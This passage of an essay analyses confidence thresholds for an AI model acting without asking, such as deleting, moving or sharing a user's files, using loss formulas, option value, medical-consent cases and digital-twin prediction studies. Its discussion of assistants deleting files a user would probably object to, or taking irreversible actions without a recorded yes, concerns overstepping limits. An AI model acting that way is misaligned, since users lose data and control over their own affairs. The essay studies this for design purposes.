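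The other option is to allow the action above some level of confidence, such as 95%. Jackson and Smith show that this leads to conflict when two skiers are each about to set off a separate avalanche, because the rule may allow shooting each skier but forbid shooting both. Similarly, if an assistant is 96% sure, for each of two unrelated folders, that the owner would agree to its deletion, the rule allows each deletion. But the chance that both owners would agree is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so the rule forbids deleting both.

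The conflict gets much worse at the scale of a commercial product. If an assistant is 99% sure about each of 1,000 independent deletions, the chance that every owner would agree is about 1 in 23,000. To be 95% sure of wronging nobody, it would need to be about 99.995% sure of each deletion. It would need to be even more certain for a million deletions, so each owner's protection would depend on how many other customers the company had, which seems arbitrary.

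A defender of the bar can reply that each owner's rights are separate, so the assistant should judge each deletion alone. This is sensible, but it makes the bar an ordinary threshold, and justifying 95% rather than 90% or 99% still requires comparing the two errors.

A rule against acting without a recorded yes avoids these puzzles, and developers can reasonably use one for actions such as permanently deleting personal files. It needs an exception for emergencies in which the person can't answer in time and waiting would be much worse than a mistake. The rule also blocks some actions that would do more good than harm on average. Suppose a full disk is a loss of 10, a mistaken deletion is a loss of 100, and an assistant is 99% sure that an unreachable owner would agree to a deletion. Deleting then has an average net benefit of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9. A developer who forbids it is in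 effect treating acting unasked as a wrong of at least 8.9, nearly as bad as the full disk. That may be right for family photos. For old screenshots, if a full disk is a loss of 1 and a mistaken deletion a loss of 10, the wrong would need to be only 0.89, but many owners would say that deleting a screenshot they didn't want isn't a wrong at all.

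## Adjusting for what can be undone

The photo assistant's threshold of 0.91 applies when a mistaken deletion is final. If the owner can get the photos back, a mistake does less damage and the assistant needs less confidence to act. How much less depends mainly on whether the owner will notice the mistake in time.

### The repair formula

Let *d* be the chance that somebody notices a false attribution and undoes it in time, *r* the loss from the repair, and *L* the lasting loss if nobody repairs it. The expected loss from a false attribution is then

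*F* = *d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*

In the photo case, *L* is 100 and *M*, the loss from a missed endorsement, is 10. Suppose the assistant now moves the folder to online storage, keeps it there for 30 days, and messages the owner about it. (Files in the laptop's own bin would still take up disk space.) If 95% of the owners who object read the message and restore the folder in time, at a loss of 2 each, *F* is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9 instead of 100.

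If the owner can't answer, the confidence needed to act, *F*/(*F* + *M*), falls from 0.91 to 0.41. If the owner can answer and asking has a loss of 1, the confidence needed to act without asking falls from 0.99 to about 0.86.

| Chance that the owner undoes a mistake | *F* | Delete above, if the owner can't answer | Delete without asking above, if the owner can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
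| 0.50 | 51 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 11.8 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 3.0 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

A backup can reduce the owner's expected loss more than a better prediction can. If the folder is backed up and the assistant is 95% confident that the owner would endorse deleting it, the expected loss from deleting it is about 0.35. Without a backup, the assistant would have to be 99.7% sure to keep the loss that low, and few developers could make its predictions that accurate.

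Mistakes that nobody catches account for 5 of the remaining loss of 6.9. Halving the effort of restoring a folder would therefore lower *F* by only about 1, while halving the share of mistakes that go uncaught would lower it by about 2.5.

Developers can easily overestimate *d*. Someone who opens a folder about once every three years has roughly a 3% chance of opening it during the 30 days when the backup exists. If the assistant says nothing, *F* is therefore about 97 and the threshold stays at 0.91, so nearly all of the protection comes from the message. To measure *d*, developers have to ask a sample of owners whether they object, then check how many of the objectors got their photos back. Counting restored folders isn't enough, because it misses the owners who never noticed.

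Only recovery routes that the developer has tested should count, because standard recovery tools can fail, as they did with Nick Davidov's family photos.

### Acting when the person probably objects

With a threshold of 0.41, an assistant that predicts a 45% chance of endorsement should delete the folder, even though it predicts a 55% chance that the owner will object. Keeping the folder has an expected loss of 0.45 × 10, or 4.5, while deleting it has an expected loss of 0.55 × 6.9, or about 3.8. Should an assistant change a person's files when the person would probably object, just because the person can undo the change?

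If the owner can answer, the assistant should ask, since 45% is well inside the range for asking. The problem arises only when the owner can't be reached, and even then the calculation probably leaves something out.

These thresholds leave out *w*, the wrong of acting unasked, which restoring the folder doesn't repair. A *w* of 5 raises the threshold for a permanent deletion only from 0.91 to 0.95. With the backup, the same *w* raises the threshold from 0.41 to 0.70, and a *w* of only 1.6 raises it above 0.50. The easier a mistake is to repair, the more the threshold depends on how much the person's final say is worth.

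The repair loss may also be too low. In 100 such cases, about 55 owners would find that the assistant had removed something they wanted, and some would stop trusting it with anything. If the hassle and the lost trust together come to 10 instead of 2, the threshold is 0.59.

For routine conveniences such as freeing disk space, a developer could sensibly set a minimum threshold of 0.50, whatever the formula gives. But that minimum would be a mistake where holding back does serious harm. If a full disk is about to cut off a wedding recording, most people would want the assistant to move old photos online without asking, even if the owner usually hates having files moved.

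### The value of waiting

An assistant that can't undo an action may still be able to postpone it. Economists have studied this choice using the example of whether to develop wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the main result in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Fisher (1997) restates it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, using a tract of land that someone can develop now, in a second period or never. Development is permanent, and nobody will know until the second period how valuable the land will be if left alone.

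An analyst who ignores this future knowledge works out the average benefit of each option and picks the higher one. Fisher admits to having done this himself. But an owner who waits can choose after learning the answer, so the right comparison is

value of waiting = average of (the best choice in each case) − best of (the average for each choice)

This value is never negative. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives an example in which the land is a forest. If the forest turns out to be valuable, waiting and then preserving it is worth 320, while waiting and then developing it is worth 140. If it turns out to be less valuable, developing it is still worth 140, but preserving it is worth only 60. Someone who waits can choose the option worth more in either case.

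Now suppose a photo assistant can only delete permanently and is 95% sure that the owner would agree. Its only doubt is whether the photos also exist online, which tonight's sync will settle. Deleting now gains 10 in 95 cases out of 100 and loses 100 in the other 5, for an average gain of 4.5. After the sync, the assistant can delete only in the 95 good cases, for an average gain of 9.5. Waiting therefore adds 5 to the average gain. If another evening with a full disk subtracts 2, the assistant should wait, even though 95% is above the two-option threshold of 91%.

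Waiting is worthwhile here because the assistant will learn something and can't undo the deletion. If the assistant learns nothing from the sync, waiting loses 2 and gains nothing. If the assistant can use the 30-day backup, deleting now gains about 9.2 on average, more than the 7.5 from waiting.

Information can justify a delay even if it would reveal only some of the objections. If it would reveal a fraction *k* of them, waiting is better when *k*(1 − *p*)*F* is greater than the loss from the delay. In this example, the sync would need to reveal more than 40% of the objections.

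Fisher points out that none of this requires risk aversion, so a developer who has multiplied the cost ratio to allow for a cautious owner hasn't yet accounted for the value of waiting.

Estimates of the value of keeping a choice open while learning more vary a great deal. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rican forests found that this value justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to learn more for a year offset more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. A developer has to work out what the assistant could learn and how soon, because waiting doesn't help if no new information is coming.

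### Treating first and finding out later

In 2017, doctors in Miami faced a decision in which the patient had apparently refused the reversible option. Paramedics had brought an unconscious 70-year-old man to Jackson Memorial Hospital with breathing problems, a high blood alcohol level and no identification. A tattoo across his chest read "Do Not Resuscitate", followed by a signature.

The doctors described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They at first decided not to honour the tattoo, citing the principle of "not choosing an irreversible path when faced with uncertainty" (Medical Xpress, *US man's tattoo leaves doctors with life-or-death dilemma*, 2017). This decision left the team "conflicted" (Advisory Board, 2017). They gave the man basic care to gain time.

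The doctors then consulted the hospital's ethicists, who advised them to honour the tattoo. In WHYY's *When a tattoo means life or death. Literally*, the ethicist Kenneth Goodman explains that the man had taken the trouble to get the tattoo and probably saw it in the mirror often. It might therefore be a better guide to his current wishes than a form he had signed and forgotten. The doctors wrote a do-not-resuscitate order. Social workers then obtained an official Florida form that matched the tattoo, and the man died the next day, according to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *‘Do Not Resuscitate’ Tattoo Raises Ethical Issues*.

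The doctors had reason to hesitate. *DNR Tattoos* (Cooper and Aronowitz, 2012) describes the only earlier case they could find, from San Francisco. A 59-year-old man came into hospital for an amputation with "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest. When his doctors asked, he told them he did want resuscitation, although not prolonged attempts. He had got the tattoo years before as the penalty for losing a drunken poker bet with fellow hospital workers. His doctors suggested removing it, but he declined because he didn't think anyone would take it seriously.

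Two tattoos, one sincere and one not, are too few to give a useful base rate. The main difference for the doctors was that they could ask the man in San Francisco whether he meant his.

Blumenthal, Beamer and colleagues (2018), in *More on an Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo*, objected that the reasoning behind the Miami doctors' first decision could undermine every advance directive, since a doctor can always suggest that the patient has changed their mind. ACEP Now (2018), a magazine for emergency physicians, criticised the ethicists instead. It recommended treating first when a patient's wishes are unclear and scaling back once doctors know more, because medical ethics treats withdrawing life support as equivalent to never starting it. It also cited research in which only about half of emergency patients correctly understood the term "Do Not Resuscitate".

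Blumenthal and colleagues are right that the principle would justify setting aside any directive, because none is free of doubt. But a few hours of basic care while social workers looked for a form was a modest imposition, and the search had a good chance of finding something. Chest compressions followed by weeks on a ventilator would have been a much greater imposition, even if doctors could later switch the ventilator off. So the doctors' first step was a reasonable way to learn more, but a policy of treating him until someone produced a perfect document would have been much harder to defend.

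### Cruzan and the standard of proof

American courts use standards of proof, which work much like thresholds, to decide whether evidence of a patient's wishes is strong enough for doctors to take a step they can't reverse. Under the ordinary civil standard, the side that is more likely to be right wins, so the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard that puts more of the risk on the side that has to meet it. It has no official number, but a judge who read it as 90% would be treating a wrong ruling for that side as nine times as bad as a wrong ruling against it.

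The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) concerned Nancy Cruzan, whom a 1983 car crash had left in a persistent vegetative state, with reflexes but no sign of awareness. Her parents asked the hospital to stop giving her food and water through a tube. A trial judge approved because Cruzan had told a housemate that she wouldn't want to live unless she could do so "at least halfway normally". Missouri's highest court required clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, found this evidence unreliable, and reversed the decision.

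In Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health (1990), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment. Chief Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion reasoned that wrongly withdrawing treatment cannot be corrected, while wrongly continuing it may later be corrected or have its effects limited. Medicine may advance, new evidence of the patient's wishes may appear, the law may change, or the patient may die anyway. The majority accepted that Missouri's rule might have frustrated Nancy Cruzan's own wishes, but said that no general rule works faultlessly.

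Justice Brennan's dissent replied that, for the patient, "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable". Wrongly continuing treatment prolongs a condition the patient found degrading, extends the family's suffering and distorts how people remember the patient. Stopping later can't undo any of that. Brennan also doubted that the error would later be corrected. He called the discovery of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible", and noted that apparently only a brain transplant could have restored Cruzan's consciousness.

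He also denied that continued treatment was the "status quo". He argued that without the state's interference, the status quo would have been the natural result of her accident and her family's decision. A software developer can similarly make almost any action look cautious by calling it the default.

The repair formula helps locate the disagreement because it applies to missed endorsements as well as false attributions. When the action is withdrawing treatment, a missed endorsement means continuing to treat a patient who wanted to stop. Suppose wrongly withdrawing treatment has a loss of 100 and wrongly continuing it forever has a loss of 50. The threshold for withdrawal is then 0.67. If half of the wrong continuations are later corrected, leaving a loss of only 5, the expected loss from a missed endorsement, *M*, falls to 27.5 and the threshold rises to 0.78. This is the majority's argument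 for a higher standard of proof. But if the years of unwanted treatment before the correction count as a loss of 40, *M* is 45 and the threshold is 0.69. On Brennan's view, the possibility of a correction should hardly affect the standard of proof.

Later events supported each side on a different point. The majority was right that new evidence might appear. New witnesses testified that Cruzan had said she wouldn't want machines to keep her alive, and her doctor, who had favoured continuing the feeding, changed his mind. On 14 December 1990, less than six months after the Supreme Court's decision, a Missouri judge found clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, and she died 12 days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Comatose Woman Dies 12 Days After Life Support Is Halted* (1990). But she had been unconscious for nearly eight years by then, and her family had spent three of them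 in a legal fight. If she had never wanted the tube, the judge's ruling could not undo the wrong already done to her.

### Erring on the side of life

The majority's reasoning reappeared as a political slogan in 2005, in the case of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman who had spent 15 years in a persistent vegetative state. Her husband said she wouldn't have wanted to live that way. Her parents disputed both her wishes and her diagnosis. President George W. Bush said that in such cases "it is always wise to err on the side of life". The courts sided with her husband, and she died 13 days after her feeding tube was removed for the final time.

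Merrell (2009), in *Erring on the side of life*, reconstructs the argument with the example of a hunter, Hank, who sees something move in a bush. It could be a deer or his friend Bobby. If Hank fires and hits Bobby, he can't take the shot back, but if he waits and it turns out to be a deer, he can still fire. Similarly, according to the argument, doctors who are uncertain of a patient's wishes should leave a feeding tube in, because they can always remove it later but can't reverse the patient's death.

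Merrell objects that leaving the tube in can also do irreversible harm. If Schiavo didn't want to live in that state, keeping her alive violated her right to decide, and removing the tube later wouldn't undo the violation. He compares this to a wrongful conviction, where DNA evidence may free a prisoner after many years but nobody can give those years back.

A prisoner knows about the lost years, while Schiavo was probably aware of nothing. Merrell answers with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of someone who secretly spreads lies about you among people whose good opinion you value. You are harmed even if you never find out. Feinberg thinks the same is true if the lies spread after your death, though philosophers who deny that the dead have interests would disagree.

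Merrell also thinks the slogan assumes that death is the worst possible harm, which people who would choose death over a vegetative state have already rejected. This seems right, and it explains why Hank's case is much easier. Hank risks only losing a deer by waiting, while continuing to treat a patient may impose what she feared most. The argument for erring on the side of life is strongest when the delay is short and the question is still open. Neither was true in Schiavo's case by 2005, since five years earlier a Florida court had heard 18 witnesses about her wishes and found that she wouldn't have wanted the tube.

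### Wrongs that survive the undoing

Merrell's prisoner has many counterparts in software. If an assistant shares a folder of medical records with its owner's manager, the owner can withdraw access a minute later, but most of the harm remains because the owner can't make the manager forget a diagnosis.

A breach of privacy therefore needs a term that no repair removes. If *s* is the loss that follows every false attribution, whether or not the owner undoes it, then

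*F* = *s* + *d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *L*

This term may apply even to the photo assistant's backup. The backup copies the photos to online storage, and an owner who keeps private pictures off the internet may mind the copy more than the deletion. If the copy counts as a loss of 20, *F* rises from 6.9 to 26.9 and the two-option threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.73. An external drive would protect the photos without putting them online.

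Some coding agents already sort actions by whether someone can reverse them. A developer who adopts a similar rule should ask whether reversing an action would also undo its effects on the affected person, because it may restore only the files.

### When holding back is permanent

An assistant that does nothing can also cause a permanent loss. In the OECD's discussion of climate policy, waiting for better science avoids spending money that nobody can recover, but warming continues in the meantime and may be irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says more generally that delay often gradually reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes misses the opportunity altogether.

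For example, the last hotel room near a conference may be gone in an hour while the assistant's owner is on a flight. If the assistant can book the room and cancel later for a fee of 2, while missing it would be a loss of 30, the two-option threshold for booking is 2/32, or about 0.06. A developer who taught the assistant that holding back is always the safe choice would get this case wrong, because the assistant can cancel a booking but can't recover a missed room.

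A threshold of 0.06 is still too low if spending someone's money without asking is wrong in itself. With a *w* of 5, the threshold rises to 0.22. An assistant that thinks there's a one-in-three chance the owner wants the room should still book it and send a message explaining how to cancel.

### Small steps that add up

The estimate of *d* for a single action may not hold for a hundred. An owner will probably read one message about a deleted folder, but will start ignoring them if 40 arrive each week. If *d* falls from 0.95 to 0.50 as a result, the two-option threshold should rise from 0.41 to 0.84. An assistant that keeps using 0.41 will make more and more unwanted deletions that its owner doesn't notice.

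Repairs also get harder as changes accumulate. An owner can reverse one move or rename in seconds on the day it happens. But after an assistant has renamed and moved 3,000 files over several months, and the owner has created new documents that link to them, restoring the old arrangement could be more work than living with the new one.

Some actions are reversible only because the assistant hasn't yet taken certain others. If the photos exist on the laptop, on an external drive and online, any one copy is easy to restore from the other two. An assistant that judges each deletion separately could delete the laptop copy in March and the drive copy in June, correctly classing each deletion as reversible. If a second assistant then deletes the online copy without knowing about the first two deletions, the photos are gone.

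Developers can reduce this risk by checking what would remain after all recent changes combined, including those by other programs. They can also limit how much an assistant may change before the owner reviews it, and keep a dated snapshot that lets the owner undo a whole month of changes at once. The snapshot should be stored where the assistant can't delete it, because it could otherwise look like another copy that is safe to remove.

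## Finding out how well models predict individual people

A threshold is only useful if the assistant can tell which people are more likely to agree. If its only information is that 90% of owners would agree to a deletion, it has to assign every owner the same 90% probability and will delete either everyone's folder or nobody's. Most of the evidence on whether language models can do better comes from tests of digital twins. In these tests, researchers give a model data about one person, hold back some of that person's answers, and ask the model to predict them.

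These tests mostly cover opinions, personality and choices in imagined situations. Few cover anything an assistant might do, so the results are only indirect evidence about endorsement.

### Two encouraging early results

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes twins built from interviews. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. A language model then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, as that person. The participants also took the survey themselves twice, two weeks apart. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the original twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

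*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead. Over three sessions, 2,058 US adults answered about 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, finances and background. In a fourth session they repeated 88 of the questions, which came from classic experiments on biased judgement and a study of what people would buy at different prices. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, predicted each person's answers to those 88 questions from that person's other answers. The twins scored 71.7% for accuracy and people's own repeated answers scored 81.7%, so the twins were about 88% as accurate as the people.

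That ratio overstates how well the twins did, because random answers would have scored 59.2%, or 72% of self-agreement. A more informative measure is the twins' gain over random guessing, which was 12.5 of the 22.5 percentage points between random guessing and self-agreement, or 56%.

Park and colleagues have since rerun their test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added better baselines. On 150 survey questions, people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of the rate at which people matched their own answers.

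| What the prediction used | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins closed two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and self-agreement, while twins with only demographic data closed about a twentieth, so knowing a lot about someone clearly helped on this survey. Removing a random 80% of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

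### The same people, with new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a much less encouraging result with twins of the people in Twin-2K-500. They invited those people back for 19 new studies and preregistered 164 outcomes, including how willing someone was to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job. 1,784 people took part, many in several studies. Each twin ran on GPT-4.1 and had the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

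The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. It takes the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divides it by the range of the scale, and subtracts the result from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is 1, the range is 6, and accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If the twin answers 1, accuracy is 0.33.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
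|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The first two accuracies did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Having the 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over knowing nothing about the person, which is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

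An accuracy of 0.75 also sounds better than it is. If people's answers were evenly spread from 0 to 100, a model that always predicted 50 would score 0.75.

The twins did about equally well in the tests by Toubia and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, scoring about 12 points more than random answers in both. The two papers seem to disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Peng and colleagues didn't ask people their new questions twice, so self-agreement on those questions is unknown. Assuming it was also about 82%, the twins covered 63% of the distance from random answers to self-agreement, but only 17% of the distance from a model given no information about the person. Most of the twins' gain over random answers came from predicting how people in general answer, not from predicting how individuals differ.

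Correlations can mislead in a similar way. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlation Park and colleagues had reported earlier was calculated across all the questions that one person answered. A twin can do well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across all the people who answered one question, which measures how well the twins predict who agrees more and who agrees less. The second kind of correlation is the relevant one for an assistant considering a deletion, because the assistant needs to predict whether this particular owner would object.

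### Getting people in the right order

In the table, the extra personal data raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20 but left accuracy almost unchanged. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic data might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Twins with the full data might answer 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts the two people in the right order.

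For setting a threshold, ranking people correctly can be more useful than predicting their answers closely. Suppose an assistant should act only for people who would answer 4 or higher. If two people both get a prediction of 3, the assistant can't separate them. But if the predictions are 3 and 5, and testers have found that the twins' predictions run about a point too high, they can set the cut-off at 5 and classify both people correctly.

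Predictions with a correlation of 0.20 provide little of this ordering. Suppose an assistant acts for the half of its users with the highest predicted approval. If predictions and real answers both follow bell curves, about 56% of those users will be in the more approving half, compared with 50% if the assistant had picked them at random. With a correlation of 0.59, the figure would be 70%.

A model can predict a group's average answer well without predicting which people will answer higher or lower than others. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 in which people saw one of two versions of a question. In one experiment, people took more risks when the question described outcomes as losses, and the digital twins reproduced this effect at roughly the right size. But among people who saw the same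 version, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, found the same pattern in a setting closer to an assistant's work. They interviewed office workers about how they did their jobs, built a twin of each worker from the interviews, and asked both the workers and the twins to evaluate ideas for new AI products. The overall distribution of the twins' evaluations was about right, but each twin's evaluations failed to match those of the worker it was based on.

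### How the twins distort people's answers

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first is that twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to that of a model that knew nothing about the person (0.175 of the scale away) than to the real person's answer (0.252 away).

The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were even closer to those of twins with only demographic data, differing by 0.132 of the scale. Although a full twin had hundreds of facts about someone, it mostly answered as a typical person of that age, income and political party might.

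The third is that twins predict some groups worse than others, which matters enough for fairness that it needs its own discussion below.

The fourth is a consistent bias in what the twins approve of. They trusted other people more than the participants did and viewed technology more favourably. For example, they were more accepting of hiring algorithms and considered targeted online advertising less of an intrusion on privacy. This is a bad direction for an assistant to err in, because if it underestimates how much people mind companies using their data, it will share data they would have kept private, and each such mistake is a false attribution.

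The fifth is that twins' answers are too rational and too well informed. In Twin-2K-500, one question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but the twins predicted that only 4% would. If an assistant had relied on the twins to book vaccinations for 100 people, it would have booked 96. At least 41 of those would have been for people who refused, so its precision would have been at most 57%.

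Twins sometimes reproduce human irrationality, which can also be misleading. Peng and colleagues found that their twins strongly favoured whatever option was already selected when the question came from a famous experiment, but not when the researchers had designed a new one. This is probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous experiment. A developer who tests an assistant on well-known questions may therefore be measuring the model's memory of the research literature.

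### Which people models predict worst

Peng and colleagues checked whether the twins' accuracy depended on any of the 14 demographic facts. The twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models' training data represents some groups better than others.

Richer data may reduce these differences. In their newer test, Park and colleagues compared the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups with the corresponding gap in how consistently people answered.

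| Groups compared by | Gap with demographics only | Gap with interview and survey | Gap in people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Education | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Income | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |

The last column matters because some groups may be harder to predict simply as a result of changing their answers more. For these three comparisons, the best twins' gaps were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points with richer data, and the gap by race was 1.8 points wider with interviews alone than with demographics. Gaps by gender were close to zero throughout.

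People can also be hard to predict because they are unusual, whatever group they belong to. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the author of the posts. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, they often gave scores close to the middle, or did well at one extreme and badly at the other. An average over all users hides this because most people are near the middle.

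Unequal accuracy can leave some users with much less protection than the threshold is meant to provide. Suppose an assistant reports 92% confidence for 100 owners, and 92 of them do endorse the deletion. The assistant looks perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is above the 0.91 threshold for permanently deleting photos when the owner can't answer. But suppose 80 of the owners have typical views and 94% of them endorse the deletion, while the other 20 have unusual views and only 84% of them do. About 3 of those 20 lose photos they wanted to keep. Their endorsement rate is well below the threshold, but a developer who checks only the overall figure won't see this.

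### Personal data that helps more

Personal data has improved predictions much more in other studies than in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, so that paper's results don't necessarily mean that people are hard to predict. The reasons for the difference are useful to anyone building an assistant.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from answers they had already given to a long-running survey of German households, then tested the twins on 183 other questions from the same survey. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.59, about three times the average that Peng and colleagues found. For one model, personal data raised accuracy by 10.8 points over a version given no information about the person, compared with 1.4 points in the 19 studies.

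Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. About two-thirds of the 183 concerned migration, housing, work or income, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Someone's answers about their job help a lot in predicting their income, but much less in predicting whether they would share an article. Most requests for endorsement are probably more like the question about sharing an article.

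Past answers to similar questions are especially valuable. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that digital twins of chief financial officers predicted survey answers best when they had the same person's answers from earlier rounds, and predicted poorly for first-time respondents. A new user of an assistant is like a first-time respondent, because the assistant has no earlier answers to draw on. Relevance mattered more than quantity in Zhang and Ma (2026), *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, where twins given only the information most relevant to a personality trait predicted it nearly as well as twins given everything.

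Good data doesn't help if the model can't learn from it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used choices that 132 people had made about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as age and drinking habits. For each person, the researchers showed a language model 20 of that person's choices and asked it to predict 20 more. They also fitted two simple models to the same 20 examples.

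| Method | Correct either/or predictions |
|---|---|
| Eight language models, without examples | 54–64% |
| The same models, with 20 examples | 51–64% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | 76.6% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | 82.4% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The examples helped some language models a little and made others worse, with GPT-4o's accuracy falling from 60.5% to 57.2%. Yet the 20 examples contained plenty of information about each person, as the results from the simple models show. A decision tree, which is a short series of if-then rules, could detect that one person usually favours the younger patient while another gives more weight to the patients' drinking.

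The simple models had an advantage because every choice involved the same few features. They couldn't have predicted the person's answer to an entirely new question, which a language model can at least attempt. But many of an assistant's decisions are repetitive. If it regularly asks an owner about deleting files, it could fit a small model that predicts the answer from the file's age, size and type, and use the language model only for new kinds of request.

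Other people's answers can also help predict a person's answers. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on some participants' answers to a question, then used it to predict the rest. The model was as accurate as the twins when trained on about 75 people's answers, and it matched their correlation with about 180. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650, so part of the difficulty lies in the questions or the data rather than in the language model. Park and colleagues had more success training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers. This raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, slightly above the 72.8% that Claude Opus 5.5 reached without such training.

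A developer who wants to know whether users would endorse a common action may therefore learn more by asking a few hundred of them than by buying a better model.

### Results with newer models

Models have improved since the tests of GPT-4.1, but several researchers who tried newer ones found that changing the model alone improved predictions only slightly.

| Test | Models | Result for individuals |
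|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68–72% accuracy |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek | Correlation of 0.23 at best |
| Dickerson and colleagues | GPT-4o, three Gemini models up to 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 | 51–64% correct with examples |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Qwen 3, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 | Up to 78.8% accuracy |
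| Zhang and Ma | DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b and three older models | 68–72% accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3.5 and 3.8, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout | Correlation of 0.22 at best |
| Di Cursi and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1, Mistral | No consistent gain from reading a person's posts |
| Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8% of answers matched |

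The rows use different questions and measures, so we can't use them to rank the models. Comparisons within a test are more useful. Peng and colleagues got their best overall results from GPT-4.1, though they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and Ma repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with newer models and got almost exactly the original accuracy. Two older DeepSeek models scored highest. The newer V4-Flash scored slightly lower but reproduced more of the human biases than any other model they tried.

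Wang and colleagues chose an easier test for the twins, a study in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Knowing someone's party should help a great deal in predicting these answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation with individual answers, at 0.222, compared with 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen3.8 did slightly worse than Qwen3.5, at 0.187 compared with 0.195. Giving the models a fuller description of each person improved their estimates of the average answers in some cases and worsened them in others.

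Claude Opus 5.5 produced the strongest results on attitudes, but Park and colleagues gave it a two-hour interview and a set of survey answers for each person. With only demographic data, it did barely better than guessing the most common answer. Few assistants will have a comparable interview with their users. They are more likely to have emails and messages, which resemble the Facebook posts that gave Di Cursi and colleagues' models no consistent advantage. Those models were older, and a current one might predict better from the same posts.

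### Reading a reported accuracy

Someone who sells an assistant may say that it predicts its users' choices with 92% accuracy. That figure means little without the base rate for the same decisions and the users' self-agreement, which together give a rough score:

share of the possible improvement = (accuracy − baseline) / (self-agreement − baseline)

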